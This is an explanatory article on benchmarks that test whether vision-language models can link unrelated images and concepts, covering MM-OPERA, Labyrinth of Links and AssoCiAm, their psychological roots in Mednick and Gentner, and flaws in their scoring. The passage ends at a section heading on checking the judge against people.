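# Testing whether vision-language models can link unrelated images and concepts

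## Association, analogy and surface matching

Vision-language models are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Many tests of these models cover what a picture shows. A smaller group of benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) covers how things that look unrelated are connected. For example, *MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) shows models an armadillo and a piece of Kevlar fabric and has them explain the connection, which is that both protect. In other benchmarks, the model has to complete a pair of pictures so that they are related in the same way as another pair, or find the story that shares a pattern with a picture.

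Psychologists gave tasks like these to people long before benchmark designers borrowed them, along with the theories behind them, to test machines. The two main theories are Sarnoff Mednick's account of creativity as the linking of remote ideas and Dedre Gentner's account of analogy as a match between relations. The benchmarks also inherited an old problem with the tasks, which is that a solver can often reach the right answer without working out any relation.

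### How an image reaches the language model

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder turns the image into a sequence of embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often one for each small patch of the picture. The language model has its own embeddings for pieces of text and cannot use the encoder's embeddings directly, so the projector, which is also trained, converts them into the language model's format. The language model then processes image and text as one sequence, and *LatentLens* (2026) explains that text positions can draw on the content of image positions.

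The language model works on a translation of the picture, which is coarser in some models than in others. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), a paper on the information lost in this step, describes several designs. LLaVA's projector keeps one embedding per patch, Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches, and Idefics2 reduces the whole image to a fixed-size representation. This complicates any test that uses pictures, because a model that fails to connect a photograph of a golf ball with a photograph of a house may be bad at making connections, or may not have recognised golf in the first photograph.

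### Mednick and the Remote Associates Test

Mednick (1962), in *The associative basis of the creative process*, set out to explain all creative thinking, in both art and science, by association. For the benchmarks, an association is a meaningful link between two or more items that are not obviously related. Mednick claimed that creative thinking combines such items into something new that meets a requirement or is useful, and that the result is more creative when the items are further apart. The items can come together by serendipity, when chance brings the ideas together; by similarity, when the ideas resemble each other; or by mediation, when a third idea is linked to both.

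The Remote Associates Test turns mediation into a puzzle. The solver gets three cue words and must find a fourth word that goes with each of them. *CREATE* (Yang, Jangra and Muresan, 2026) gives the example of "sandwich", "golf" and "house". The answer is "club", which has a different meaning in "club sandwich", "golf club" and "clubhouse". The words that each cue readily brings to mind, such as "bread" for "sandwich", "ball" for "golf" and "roof" for "house", don't fit the other two cues. For most people, "club" is far down the list of words they associate with "sandwich", so the solver has to get past the obvious words to reach it.

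The classic test has thirty items, and the links in them vary in kind. *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* gives the example of "same", "tennis" and "head", where the answer is "match". "Match" is a synonym of "same", is often used with "tennis", and forms the compound "match head". Researchers who wanted more uniform items later wrote versions in which the answer always forms a compound or phrase with each cue, such as "drop", "coat" and "summer", which "rain" solves. That item comes from *Assessing creativity independently of language*, which pairs a German set of compound problems with a version for people that replaces the three words with two pictures. This kind of test therefore included pictures before anyone used it on vision-language models.

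Mednick also proposed a reason why some people are better at this. Everyone's associations to a word form a hierarchy from strong to weak. In a steep hierarchy, "table" brings up "chair" and little else, while in a flat one, "leg" and "food" are nearly as available as "chair". Mednick thought that creative people have flat hierarchies. Benedek and Neubauer (2013) tested this in *Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*. They had 150 students write down everything that came to mind in a minute for each of six words, then compared the most and least creative thirds. The two groups' hierarchies were equally steep, but the creative group was faster, at about 16 associations a minute against 13. Since everybody's answers get rarer as they go on, the faster people reached the uncommon ones sooner.

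That makes it hard to read a model's score as a measure of creativity, because speed of recall means little in a computer. Benedek and Neubauer add that psychologists have repeatedly questioned whether the test measures creativity even in people. It does measure whether a solver can find a distant link, but not how the solver finds it. Connell and Banks (2026), in *From Co-Occurrence to Creativity*, report three experiments, with 80, 80 and 60 people, in which statistics on which words occur together predicted performance on every form of the test they tried. Language models can pick up the same statistics from the text they learn from. "Golf club" and "club sandwich" are common phrases, and a solver that has absorbed them can produce "club" without any idea of how a club relates to golf.

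The puzzle does not require the linked words to share the same relation. "Club" correctly links "golf" and "sandwich", even though it names a tool for the game in one case and a type of sandwich in the other. Analogy is stricter because the same relation must hold in both pairs.

### Gentner's structure-mapping theory

Gentner (1983) argues in *Structure-Mapping* that the strength of an analogy depends on shared relations, not on the number of shared features. The analogy 3:6::2:4 (three is to six as two is to four) is no better than 3:6::200:400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters, and it holds in each pair. Likewise, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to provide power, whether or not they have the same shape.

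The theory explains this by distinguishing attributes from relations. An attribute is a property of one thing, written LARGE(x). A relation holds between two or more things, as in COLLIDE(x, y). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when one collision CAUSES another. On this account, a person interprets an analogy by pairing up the objects in the two domains, discarding their attributes, and carrying the relations across.

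Gentner's main example is the comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system, which goes back to Rutherford's model of the atom. The sun pairs with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The relations between the sun and the planet carry over, so the electron revolves around the nucleus, and the nucleus attracts the electron and is more massive than it. The sun's yellow color doesn't carry over, because it is an attribute rather than a relation.

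When people compare the atom to the solar system, they do not infer that the nucleus is hot, even though "hotter than" has the same logical form as "more massive than". Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle, which holds that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution constrain one another, so a weaker attraction, for instance, would put the planet further out. The force between sun and planet is F = Gmm′/R², where m and m′ are the masses, R is the distance and G is a constant. The force between nucleus and electron has the same form, with electric charges in place of the masses, and temperature appears in neither equation.

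The distinction between attributes and relations also separates other kinds of comparison. Another star system is literally similar to ours because it shares both attributes and relations with it. A sunflower looks like the sun but shares no relations with it, which Gentner calls a mere appearance match. Analogy requires shared relations but not shared attributes, though the boundary between analogy and literal similarity is gradual.

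Many tests use the four-term form A:B::C:D, in which the solver finds D by applying the relation between A and B to C. *Analogy*, an encyclopedia entry by Gentner (2025), gives the example "horse is to donkey as wolf is to fox". It also reports that people find an analogy easier when corresponding objects look alike, and harder when an object resembles one it doesn't correspond to. In a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, people had to make a persuasive case by analogy in a situation that had the same structure as the plot of a film they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of them thought of the film and used it, compared with 30 per cent when it did not.

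### Why a right answer is not enough

Relational inference means working out how items relate and using that relation to reach an answer. Surface matching means answering from shared objects, colours, topics or frequent word pairings, without using the relation. A picture test that the psychologists Goswami and Brown gave to children in 1990 shows why the definition includes word pairings, even though they can't be seen in a picture.

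The children saw drawings of a bird, a nest and a dog, and chose among a doghouse, a bone, a cat and another dog. The right answer is the doghouse, because a dog lives in a doghouse as a bird lives in a nest. *Cognitive load and semantic analogies searching semantic space* points out that dogs and doghouses are so strongly associated that children would often choose the doghouse even without seeing the bird and the nest. The score therefore doesn't distinguish children who worked out the relation "lives in" from children who only know what goes with dogs.

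Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers. In a similar item from Piaget's work, which Gentner (1995) describes, children are shown that a bicycle goes with its handlebars and choose a picture to go with a ship. Nine-year-olds could pick the rudder, but five-year-olds often picked a seagull, which is part of a wider shift in childhood from matching things to matching relations. Picking the seagull shows that a child is answering from the topic, while picking the rudder shows much less about the child's reasoning, since ships and rudders are also associated.

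Even carefully written items can have this problem, because things that look alike in ordinary life often share relations, as Gentner notes in the 2025 entry. An item taken from ordinary life will therefore tend to reward matching by appearance as well as matching by relations. The answer may also have been in a language model's training data, which Gentner counts among the key questions in the dispute over whether such models reason by analogy.

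A designer who wants to separate the two explanations has to change one part of an item and hold the rest still. The explanations then predict different things:

| Change to the item | If the model uses relational inference | If the model uses surface matching |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, same relation | It still gives the answer that fits the relation | It loses its cue, and guesses or picks a lookalike |
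| Same objects, new relation | Its answer changes with the relation | Its answer stays the same |
| Words in place of the images | Its score holds, or rises if it had misread the images | Its score falls if it went by looks, and holds or rises if it went by word pairings |

The dog item shows how the second change works. If a worm replaces the nest while the dog and the four choices stay the same, the relation becomes "eats" and the right answer becomes the bone. A solver that was relying on the association between "dog" and "doghouse" will still choose the doghouse.

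*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) sets relational matching against object matching in a single question. The model sees samples that share a pattern, such as small, large, small. One option, the relational match, repeats the pattern with a new shape and, where possible, new colours and sizes. The other, the object match, reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Because each option fits only one kind of matching, the model's choice is evidence of which kind it used.

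Even with a clean change, a model whose score drops on new objects may have been matching surfaces, or it may have trouble recognising the new objects. A text-only condition, which replaces the images with words or descriptions, helps separate these explanations. Yang and colleagues use the simplest version, giving the model the three cue words instead of the three photographs. If a model solves the puzzle from words but not from pictures, it can evidently get from those cues to the answer, and its trouble starts with the images. This result doesn't show whether the model used a relation or a familiar phrase, because "golf club" is just as familiar in text, and the cue words now include half of it.

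### Three kinds of task

The benchmarks use three kinds of task, and surface matching gets into each by a different route.

In a **find-the-link** task, the model has to say what connects items that seem unrelated, as in the Remote Associates Test or the pairing of an armadillo with Kevlar. If the answer is a single word, the model can get it from common phrases. An explanation can be too vague, since "both are tough" is true of the armadillo and Kevlar but also of many other pairs. A question may also have several good answers, which makes it hard to say in advance what the model should answer if the designer swaps one of the objects.

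A **transfer-the-relation** task gives the model an example pair and asks it to complete a second pair with the same relation. In one item that Huang and colleagues use, the example pairs a bald eagle with basketball, so a lion goes with football, because each animal is the national symbol of the country where the sport began. But the England football team has three lions on its badge, so a model could link the lion to football without using the example, much as the children could link the dog to the doghouse.

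In a **match-by-structure** task, the model is given an item and must pick the candidate with the same organisation, although the objects, wording and even the medium may differ. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GEB-Bench*, use recursion as an example. A picture might show it as a room containing a painting of the same room, while a story might nest episodes inside episodes and return from each to the one around it. Zhang and colleagues stress that the plot, which can otherwise be about anything, should not share the picture's subject, because a model could then match the two by subject. They also note that if the story does not show the pattern clearly, a wrong choice may be due to the story rather than the model.

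## Multiple-choice tests of association: Labyrinth of Links and AssoCiAm

A find-the-link task is easiest to score as a multiple-choice question with one correct answer. A program can do the scoring, and the chance of guessing correctly is easy to calculate. But the designer has to decide in advance what counts as a link. The benchmark Labyrinth of Links counts two photographs as linked if they have the same label in an existing dataset. Another benchmark, AssoCiAm, matches a cloud with the object whose outline it has.

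### A chain of shared labels

To avoid labelling new pictures, *The Labyrinth of Links* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests association with photographs that other researchers had already labelled. The labels cover attributes (such as "metal" or "painted"), actions (such as "run" or "hit") and affordances, which are things a person can do with an object (such as "sit" or "cut"). Two pictures count as linked when they share at least one label, so a painted aeroplane is linked to a painted bus.

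The test runs as a loop:

1. The model sees a query picture and two candidates. One candidate shares a label with the query and the other shares none. The model picks one.
2. If it picks correctly, it sees the query and the right candidate again and chooses the concept they share from a list of eight. Li and colleagues call this the deduction step.
3. The program adds that concept to a memory, which is a piece of text in the next prompt. A wrong concept goes in too.
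4. The right candidate becomes the new query, and two new candidates appear.

The first wrong pick in step 1 ends the chain, and the score is the number of correct picks before it.

The test has three versions. In the single-step version, the model makes one choice with a correct memory already in the prompt. In the synchronous version, the same concept links every picture in the chain, so a model that has identified "metal" can keep using it. In the asynchronous version, two concepts alternate, such as "metal" and "furry", so the model has to switch between them.

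Li and colleagues also compared three ways of writing the memory. Structure memory is a small dictionary, with "sandwich" and "pizza" listed under "eat". Natural language memory puts the same kind of information into a sentence. Chain memory links the past steps in order, as in broccoli–eat–pizza. In the first two, a concept gains weight each time it comes up and loses a little each time it doesn't, to imitate how people remember and forget. Natural language memory usually worked best. In the single-step version, where guessing gives 50 per cent, GPT-4o picked the right candidate for attributes 84.5 per cent of the time without a memory and 89.9 per cent with natural language memory. With chain memory, its accuracy fell to just under 80 per cent.

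### From accuracy to chain length

In the paper's best-known comparison, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 27.8 correct steps on attributes, while three people averaged 140.2. Both figures come from the asynchronous version, and Gemini's is from its best memory format. GPT-4V reached 15.4, and Qwen2-VL, the best single open model, reached 4.4.

These gaps look larger than the differences in accuracy behind them. Suppose a solver has the same chance p of being right at every step. The chance of completing at least k steps is pᵏ, so the expected length of the chain is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). A solver that is right 90 per cent of the time averages 9 steps, rising to 19 at 95 per cent, 49 at 98 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. Going from 98 to 99 per cent halves the errors and so roughly doubles the chain. Guessing gives an average of one step.

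The formula also works in reverse, since a mean length of L implies an accuracy of L/(L + 1). Applied to the four pairs of attributes behind the averages, it gives:

| Pair of attributes | Gemini 1.5 Flash: mean steps | Implied accuracy per step | People: mean steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted, rusty | 97.3 | 99.0% | 431 | 99.8% |
| Fresh, cooked | 8.85 | 89.8% | 55.3 | 98.2% |
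| Furry, metal | 2.80 | 73.7% | 38.7 | 97.5% |
| Natural, ripe | 2.30 | 69.7% | 35.7 | 97.3% |

Gemini and people differ by less than one percentage point on "painted" and "rusty", but by more than 330 steps. On "natural" and "ripe", they differ by almost 28 points, but by only 33 steps. The overall step averages therefore mostly reflect "painted" and "rusty", the pair on which the model came closest to people in percentage points. Without that pair, Gemini averages about 4.7 steps and people about 43.

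The implied accuracies are rough, because steps are not fully independent (a wrong concept in the memory can cause a later mistake) and one concept in a pair may be harder than the other. The human averages are also rough, because each is based on one result from each of three people. For "furry" and "metal", those results were 16, 21 and 79. The program also stopped every chain at 500 steps. Two of the three people reached that limit on "painted" and "rusty", so the average of 431 for that pair is an underestimate.

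The gap is wider on affordances, where people averaged 144.8 steps and the best model 4.4. On actions, people averaged only 33.5 steps and the best models about 5.7. Before all these tests, Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4V check whether each labelled concept was visible in its picture, and dropped pictures that failed, which should have helped those two models. They suspect that Gemini sometimes beat GPT-4V because it did most of the checking.

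### Whether a shared label needs a relation

In Gentner's terms, "metal" is an attribute, METAL(x), not a relation. A metal spoon and a metal bridge share a property, but the test doesn't require a model to find any relation between them or within either picture. A model can label each picture separately and check which labels match.

The synchronous version can require even less, because a model with the linking concept in its memory can ignore the query. If the concept is "metal", the query and the right candidate are both metal. The wrong candidate shares no label with the query, so it isn't metal, and the model can answer correctly by picking the metal object.

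Chains also seem to run longer when the attribute is easier to see. In the synchronous version, Qwen2-VL averaged 64.5 steps on "rusty" and 1.3 on "natural", which is close to guessing. Rust has a typical colour and texture, whereas natural things have no common look. All three people tested showed the same pattern, reaching the 500-step limit on "rusty" and averaging about 17 steps on "natural". Li and colleagues tried to keep perception out of the test by choosing concepts that models recognise fairly well, but even with a correct memory written in sentences, GPT-4o picked the right picture for "natural" only 54 per cent of the time.

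Actions are closer to relations. HIT(x, y) holds between a person and a thing, and two pictures can share it even if one shows a drum and the other a tennis ball. But a model can also recognise "hitting" as a category in each picture separately, just as it recognises rust.

The deduction step gives some evidence of whether models found the intended link. On attributes, GPT-4o picked the right candidate 90 per cent of the time and named the shared concept 78 per cent of the time. On affordances the figures were 87 and 27 per cent, and for the affordance "imprint" they were 80 and 2 per cent. Some of the wrong names may be defensible, since two objects can have several uses in common. Still, the model often chose correctly without naming the intended link, which could happen if it picked the candidate that looked more like the query. Choosing the candidates at random does not prevent this.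 A stricter test would make the wrong candidate look more like the query, for example by using a rusty gate as the query and a rusty spoon and a freshly painted gate as the candidates.

A text-only condition would not settle this, because if the phrases "a rusty gate" and "a rusty spoon" replaced the photographs, the model could just match the word "rusty".

### When more than one answer is right

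Labyrinth of Links takes its answer key from dataset labels, but many association questions have no definite answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssoCiAm* that multiple-choice tests often mark a good association as wrong, and they distinguish two ways this happens. Their example asks what a round cloud resembles.

**Internal ambiguity** means that the official answer is unreasonable. For example, it might be "cat" because a cat can curl into a circle, although a cat's usual shape is nothing like the cloud. **External ambiguity** means that other options fit as well as the official answer, for instance because they are also round. In both cases, a solver who is good at spotting resemblances can be marked wrong.

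Liu and colleagues checked 70 questions from each of three older text benchmarks for these faults. They found ambiguity in 11 questions (15.7 per cent) from BiRdQA and 12 (17.1 per cent) from RiddleSense, both sets of riddles, and in 17 (24.3 per cent) from BrainTeaser, a set of lateral-thinking puzzles. With samples this small, the margin of error is eight to ten percentage points either way, but even the low end would matter. If the answer key were arbitrary for 24.3 per cent of the questions on a four-option test, a perfect solver would score only about 82 per cent on average.

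They also introduced the faults on purpose. In one set of four-option questions, they replaced right answers with absurd ones, such as "blackboard" for a shape that looked like a goblet. In another, they replaced every wrong option with one that fitted the shape as well as the right answer did. Most models' scores moved towards 25 per cent, the chance level. This result confirms that ambiguity can hide a model's ability, but the test exaggerates the effect on a real benchmark because every question in it was faulty.

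### How AssoCiAm picks its shapes and wrong options

To avoid internal ambiguity, Liu and colleagues put a known shape into each picture. They cut the outlines of objects out of photographs and had an image generator draw eight new pictures from each outline. They kept an outline only if an image classifier recognised the original object in the new pictures with an average probability above 97 per cent. Experts then chose the most typical outlines and added a few from an icon website. The generator turned each outline into a cloud, a beach or a waterfall in a natural scene, and people removed unclear results. This produced 225 pictures covering 25 kinds of object.

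To avoid external ambiguity, the wrong options must not resemble the hidden shape. An image model called DINO-v2 gives each pair of outlines a similarity score e, and a search algorithm looks for the set of options with the lowest value of

F = S + λσ²

S is the average similarity between the right answer and the wrong options. With n wrong options, S = (e₀₁ + e₀₂ + … + e₀ₙ)/n, where 0 stands for the right answer. A low S keeps rival answers out, but the wrong options could then all look alike, which would let a model pick the right answer as the odd one out. The second term guards against this by including σ², the variance of the similarities between all pairs of options, which is high when some options resemble each other much more than others do. λ sets the weight of this term. For one outline, setting λ to 0.5 instead of 0 cut the variance by about 85 per cent and raised the average similarity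 by only half a per cent.

Liu and colleagues checked the method on a pool that included lookalikes. Random selection put a rival answer into 15 per cent of the option sets, while the algorithm never did. But the formula compares only shapes. If the wrong options are all animals and the right one is a tool, a model might pick the tool without seeing it in the cloud. Liu and colleagues list this kind of elimination among the test's limitations.

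### Scores on AssoCiAm

Each picture comes with questions that offer 4, 7 or 10 options, for which the chance levels are 25, 14.3 and 10 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested 28 models and gave three people a random tenth of the questions. A selection of the scores, in per cent:

| Solver | 4 options | 7 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.3 | 39.4 | 32.2 |
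| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.6 | 39.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.3 | 37.0 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.8 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| Random answers | 22.7 | 13.6 | 10.7 |

The best models clearly beat chance, while GPT-4o mini is only a few points above it with seven or ten options. Scores fall more steeply from left to right than the extra options alone would explain. If LLaVA-OneVision-7B recognised some shapes with certainty and guessed the rest, its score on four options would mean it recognised about 38 per cent of them. It would then score about 44 per cent on ten options, but it scored 32. It may have partly recognised many shapes, well enough to rule out some options but not to choose among many.

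The scores rise with general ability. Liu and colleagues found correlations above 0.66 between the scores and results on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images from many academic disciplines. They take this as support for the theory that association builds on knowledge, perception and reasoning. A simpler explanation, that models better at reading images do better on both tests, fits equally well. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored the same as the 7-billion-parameter version, so size alone did not help that model.

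### Seeing the shape or making the association

Both papers tested only models from 2024 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced. There appear to be no published scores for newer models on either benchmark. The closest later results come from other tests with hidden shapes, and they suggest that the models' trouble was with seeing.

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) used a similar image generator to hide words and objects in 112 scenes. Asked directly what was hidden, none of the eleven models tested scored above 5.4 per cent on either words or objects, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero. Hints and advice to zoom in or out made little difference. The researchers then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, which blurs the detail and leaves the overall shape. Scores rose to between 91 and 100 per cent, with o4-mini reaching 100. Shrinking a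 picture adds nothing to a model's knowledge of what resembles what, so the models must already have been able to name the object once they could see it.

The remedy varies with the model. In *Now You See the Hate* (2026), the small Qwen2-VL-2B scored 17.0 per cent on the same pictures at full size, 2.7 per cent when they were shrunk, and 98.2 per cent when it could answer from seven versions of each picture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives evidence of what models look at instead. It used IllusionBench, in which the elements of a scene form a shape. Most image-recognition models named the scene instead of the shape about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for models whose training imitated the development of human vision.

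None of these teams tested AssoCiAm's pictures, whose shapes may be easier to see. But if the same problem held back the models AssoCiAm tested, a low score is weak evidence of a poor ability to associate. A text-only condition would be informative here, unlike in Labyrinth of Links. The designer could describe the outline in words without naming the object. A correct choice would then show that the model can match the shape once it has the right information.

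The perfect human scores suggest that the links are not remote in Mednick's sense. Real clouds are less clear-cut. Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) point out in *Diamonds in the Sky* that where one child sees a horse, others see a sheep or a zebra, and some see only a cloud. AssoCiAm gets its single right answer by hiding a definite object in the cloud, which makes the task more like recognition and less like association. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests could allow several right answers or ask open-ended questions. Huang and colleagues chose free-form answers for MM-OPERA because they think closed questions miss much of what association involves.

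## MM-OPERA: the two tasks and how answers are scored

MM-OPERA, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, has 11,497 free-form questions. Of these, 8,021 test remote-item association, in which the model explains what connects two distant items. The other 3,476 test in-context association, in which the model infers a relation from an example pair and uses it to complete a second pair. Free-form questions give the model no options to guess from or eliminate, but their answers have to be judged individually, so MM-OPERA uses another language model to judge them.

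### Finding a link and carrying one over

In a remote-item question, the model sees two pictures. It has to describe each one briefly, name the relation, and explain it in one to five sentences. For the armadillo and the Kevlar, the reference answer is "protection". Each reference answer also includes an association path, which is a chain of steps called hops. This one has four hops, two from each picture:

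- armadillo → natural armour → protection
- Kevlar → bulletproof vest → protection

Unlike in Labyrinth of Links, the model has to name the link to score well, though it could still find "protection" by considering each item separately.

An in-context question shows three pictures, and the model describes in words what a fourth should show. When the pictures are the bald eagle, basketball and the lion, the reference answer from Huang and colleagues is a football game, and it has two paths:

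- bald eagle → United States → basketball
- lion → England → football

Cricket and rugby also began in England, so either would complete the pair as well as football does. Golf would fit too, because it began in Scotland, whose royal arms also include a lion. Huang and colleagues describe the reference answer as only one possible valid response, so a fair score depends on the judge accepting the alternatives.

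Each set of four pictures yields four questions, each with a different picture missing, so the 3,476 questions come from 869 sets. If the basketball game is missing, the model has to find what goes with an eagle as football goes with a lion. Volleyball, another American invention, would also fit. If the eagle is missing, the model has to go from a sport to an animal, which leaves fewer good answers. Knowledge of where the sports began helps with all four questions in the set. Many remote-item questions also overlap, since they show the same two concepts in different photographs.

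Changing the missing picture does not change the relation, so it is a weak check for surface matching. A stronger check would keep the lion and change the example pair, for instance to an eagle and a fish, much like replacing the nest with a worm in the children's dog item.

### Paths, relationships and abilities

Huang and colleagues distinguish three types of path, which can be longer or shorter than these examples:

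| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | A → X → Y → B | Centaur → Sagittarius → Gemini → calendar for May and June |
| Convergent | A → X → Y and B → Y | Armadillo and Kevlar, which both lead to protection |
| Metaphorical | A and B together → X | Simple sums and an integral, which together suggest "from simple to complex" |

MM-OPERA also sorts the links into three relationship types. "Relation" covers general links, such as the one between the centaur and the calendar (Sagittarius and Gemini are opposite signs of the zodiac). "Mutual element" covers shared traits, such as the bad smell of stinky tofu and skunks. A bad smell is an attribute, like "metal" in Labyrinth of Links, and not a relation. "Metaphor" covers symbolic links.

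Thirteen labels describe the abilities a question is meant to require. Seven belong to perception: visual similarity, semantic object (recognising what something is), contextual sensory cues, scene contextualisation, abstract interpretation, social insight and relational perception. The other six belong to conception: functional links, causal connections, thematic links, cultural reference, hierarchical association and analogical reasoning.

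The labels are imprecise. The question about the centaur and the calendar is labeled "causal connections", although neither causes the other. Another question pairs a peach basket, the original goal in basketball, with a modern hoop and asks for the counterpart to a phonograph. Like every in-context question, this is an analogy, but it isn't labeled "analogical reasoning". A low score under a label is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability named by that label.

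### How volunteers built the questions

The research team wrote 10 to 20 example questions for each of the thirteen labels. Volunteers, mostly undergraduate and graduate students, then wrote more in the same style, using pictures from sources such as Wikimedia Commons. The questions cover 22 subject areas and draw on 15 languages, often through puns and proverbs. One question links a map of the Sahara to the Chinese cartoon character Sanmao, because a Taiwanese author who wrote about living in the Sahara used the same name.

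The team screened every question, two volunteers who had not worked on it reviewed it, and the researchers reviewed it again. Five team members then rated its difficulty, and the team dropped about 5 per cent of the questions as too trivial or obscure. Huang and colleagues argue that the written paths made these checks stricter, because reviewers could follow the reasoning hop by hop.

Some reference answers still contain mistakes. One pairs the musical key of C major with "see" and G major with "glee" on the basis that each word sounds like the letter, but "glee" does not sound like G. Another, which Huang and colleagues use as an example for the judge, gives 1886 as the opening year of both the Statue of Liberty and the Eiffel Tower. The tower opened in 1889, and the path for this answer dates it to 2010. Two errors among the few published examples don't give an error rate for the whole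 benchmark, but they matter when the judge compares answers with the reference.

About a third of the questions and reference answers (33.35 per cent) come from the Remote Associates Test, and another 4 per cent come from a picture version of it. The problem of familiar phrases therefore applies here too. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* that the test's items are public, so models may have seen them in training. This is partly why they wrote new clues for their own text benchmark. In MM-OPERA, a model must first recognise what the pictures show, which makes a memorised answer harder to use, but still possible.

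### Scoring an answer from 0 to 4

The judge sees the model's written answer and the reference answer, but not the pictures. It gives a score from 0 to 4:

| Points | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Accurate, consistent and as insightful as the reference answer |
| 3 | Reasonable, but incomplete or missing a key insight |
| 2 | Somewhat relevant, but shallow, too broad or missing critical reasoning |
| 1 | Vague or uncertain, or gives up |
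| 0 | Contains factual errors or inventions |

Calling two items unrelated can score higher than inventing a link between them. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 1 point for calling the centaur and the calendar "unrelated", while Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0 for making up a story set in the desert to connect the Sahara to the cartoon character. A safe, general answer scores higher than either. GPT-4o saw a face made of Oreo cookies and a castle whose parts form a QR code, and answered that both show creativity. It got 2 points even though it missed the reference answer, "hidden symbols".

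The judge's instructions also limit how open the questions are. In one example, the film *Amélie* is paired with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to find a partner for a film set in Macau. The reference answer is the New Lisboa Hotel, but the Macau Tower gets 4 points because it follows the same relation. By that standard, cricket should also get 4. An answer that uses a different relation scores lower, because the instructions assign 2 points to answers that don't match the intended reasoning at all. In a remote-item question the relation is the answer, so a model that noticed that armadillo shells and Kevlar are both strong yet flexible might get only 2 points for a good link.

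Even cricket might not get full marks in practice. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers to factual questions that people considered correct but the reference answers did not cover. Model judges that saw only the references gave these answers an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also had relevant facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78. That study's questions have more definite answers than MM-OPERA's, and MM-OPERA's judge has explicit instructions to accept alternatives. But the judge still has to know that cricket began in England, which the reference answer doesn't mention.

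Huang and colleagues summarise the scores in four figures:

- **Score rate** is the average score as a percentage of the maximum of 4.
- **HR-4** is the percentage of answers that get 4 points.
- **HR-3** is the percentage that get 3 or 4 points.
- **ΔHR** is HR-3 minus HR-4, so it is the percentage that get exactly 3 points.

A model that gave only bland 2-point answers would have a score rate of 2/4, or 50 per cent, without finding any of the intended links. A model that got 4 points on half the questions and 0 on the rest would have the same score rate, but its HR-4 would be 50 per cent, while the first model's would be 0. Most of the models that Huang and colleagues tested had score rates between about 40 and 63 per cent, so we can learn little about them from the score rate alone.

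The rubric doesn't support Huang and colleagues' use of ΔHR as a measure of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. An answer gets 3 points for being incomplete, not for being different. An original link gets 4 points if the judge accepts it and probably 2 if it doesn't, and neither score counts towards ΔHR. If a model improved its 3-point answers to 4 points, its ΔHR would fall. Each question also calls for only one answer, which leaves little room to show a range of ideas.

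### Scoring the path

Two answers can both get 4 points even if one explains the link much better. To capture this difference, Huang and colleagues also have the judge rewrite each answer as a path and rate every hop in three ways:

- **Reasonableness (R)**, from 0 to 1, is how logical the step is.
- **Distinctiveness (D)**, from 0 to 1, is how clear and specific its concepts are.
- **Knowledgeability (K)**, either 0 or 1, is whether it draws on real knowledge of the subject.

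The quality of a step is

s = αRD + (1 − α)K

With α = 0.9, as in the paper, K adds at most 0.1. R and D are multiplied, so a logical but vague step does badly. With R = 1, D = 0.5 and K = 1, for instance, s is 0.55. The score for a path of n steps is

S = s₁δ + s₂δ² + … + sₙδⁿ

With δ = 0.9, the first step counts for 90 per cent of its quality, the second for 81 per cent, the third for about 73 per cent, and so on. Huang and colleagues write that this weighting favours efficient and precise paths, and add in their conference slides that it penalises overly long reasoning.

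The formula usually gives longer paths higher scores. Two steps of quality 0.8 score 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 1.37, while four steps of quality 0.5 score 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 1.55, so the longer path scores higher despite its weaker steps. Later steps add less to the score, but adding a step at the end never lowers it. Inserting a very poor step earlier can lower the score, because it pushes the other steps back. At the start of the two-step path, the inserted step would need a quality below about 0.15 to do so.

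One of Huang and colleagues' examples for the judge has this problem. The pictures show bread and wine and the number 12, and the reference answer is the Last Supper. Its path has three hops, so it could score at most 2.44. The example answer is the broader "Christian symbolism", reached in four hops through the Eucharist and the twelve apostles. All four hops get perfect ratings, for a total of 3.10. The vaguer answer therefore scores higher than the reference answer could, because its path is one hop longer.

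The same effect complicates the evidence that the path score is useful. Huang and colleagues report that two answers with 4 points each could have path scores as different as 1.3 and 1.8, and attribute the difference to better reasoning in the second. But two perfect steps score only 1.71, so the answer with 1.8 must have had at least three steps, and some of its advantage may come from length. Dividing each path score by the highest possible score for its number of steps would correct for length. The two-step path above would then get 0.8 and the four-step path 0.5.

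Even with that correction, the score would apply to the explanation, not to the process that produced the answer. A model might link the lion to football through the three lions on the England team's badge but then write a sensible explanation about national symbols, which the judge would turn into a good path.

### Checking the judge against people

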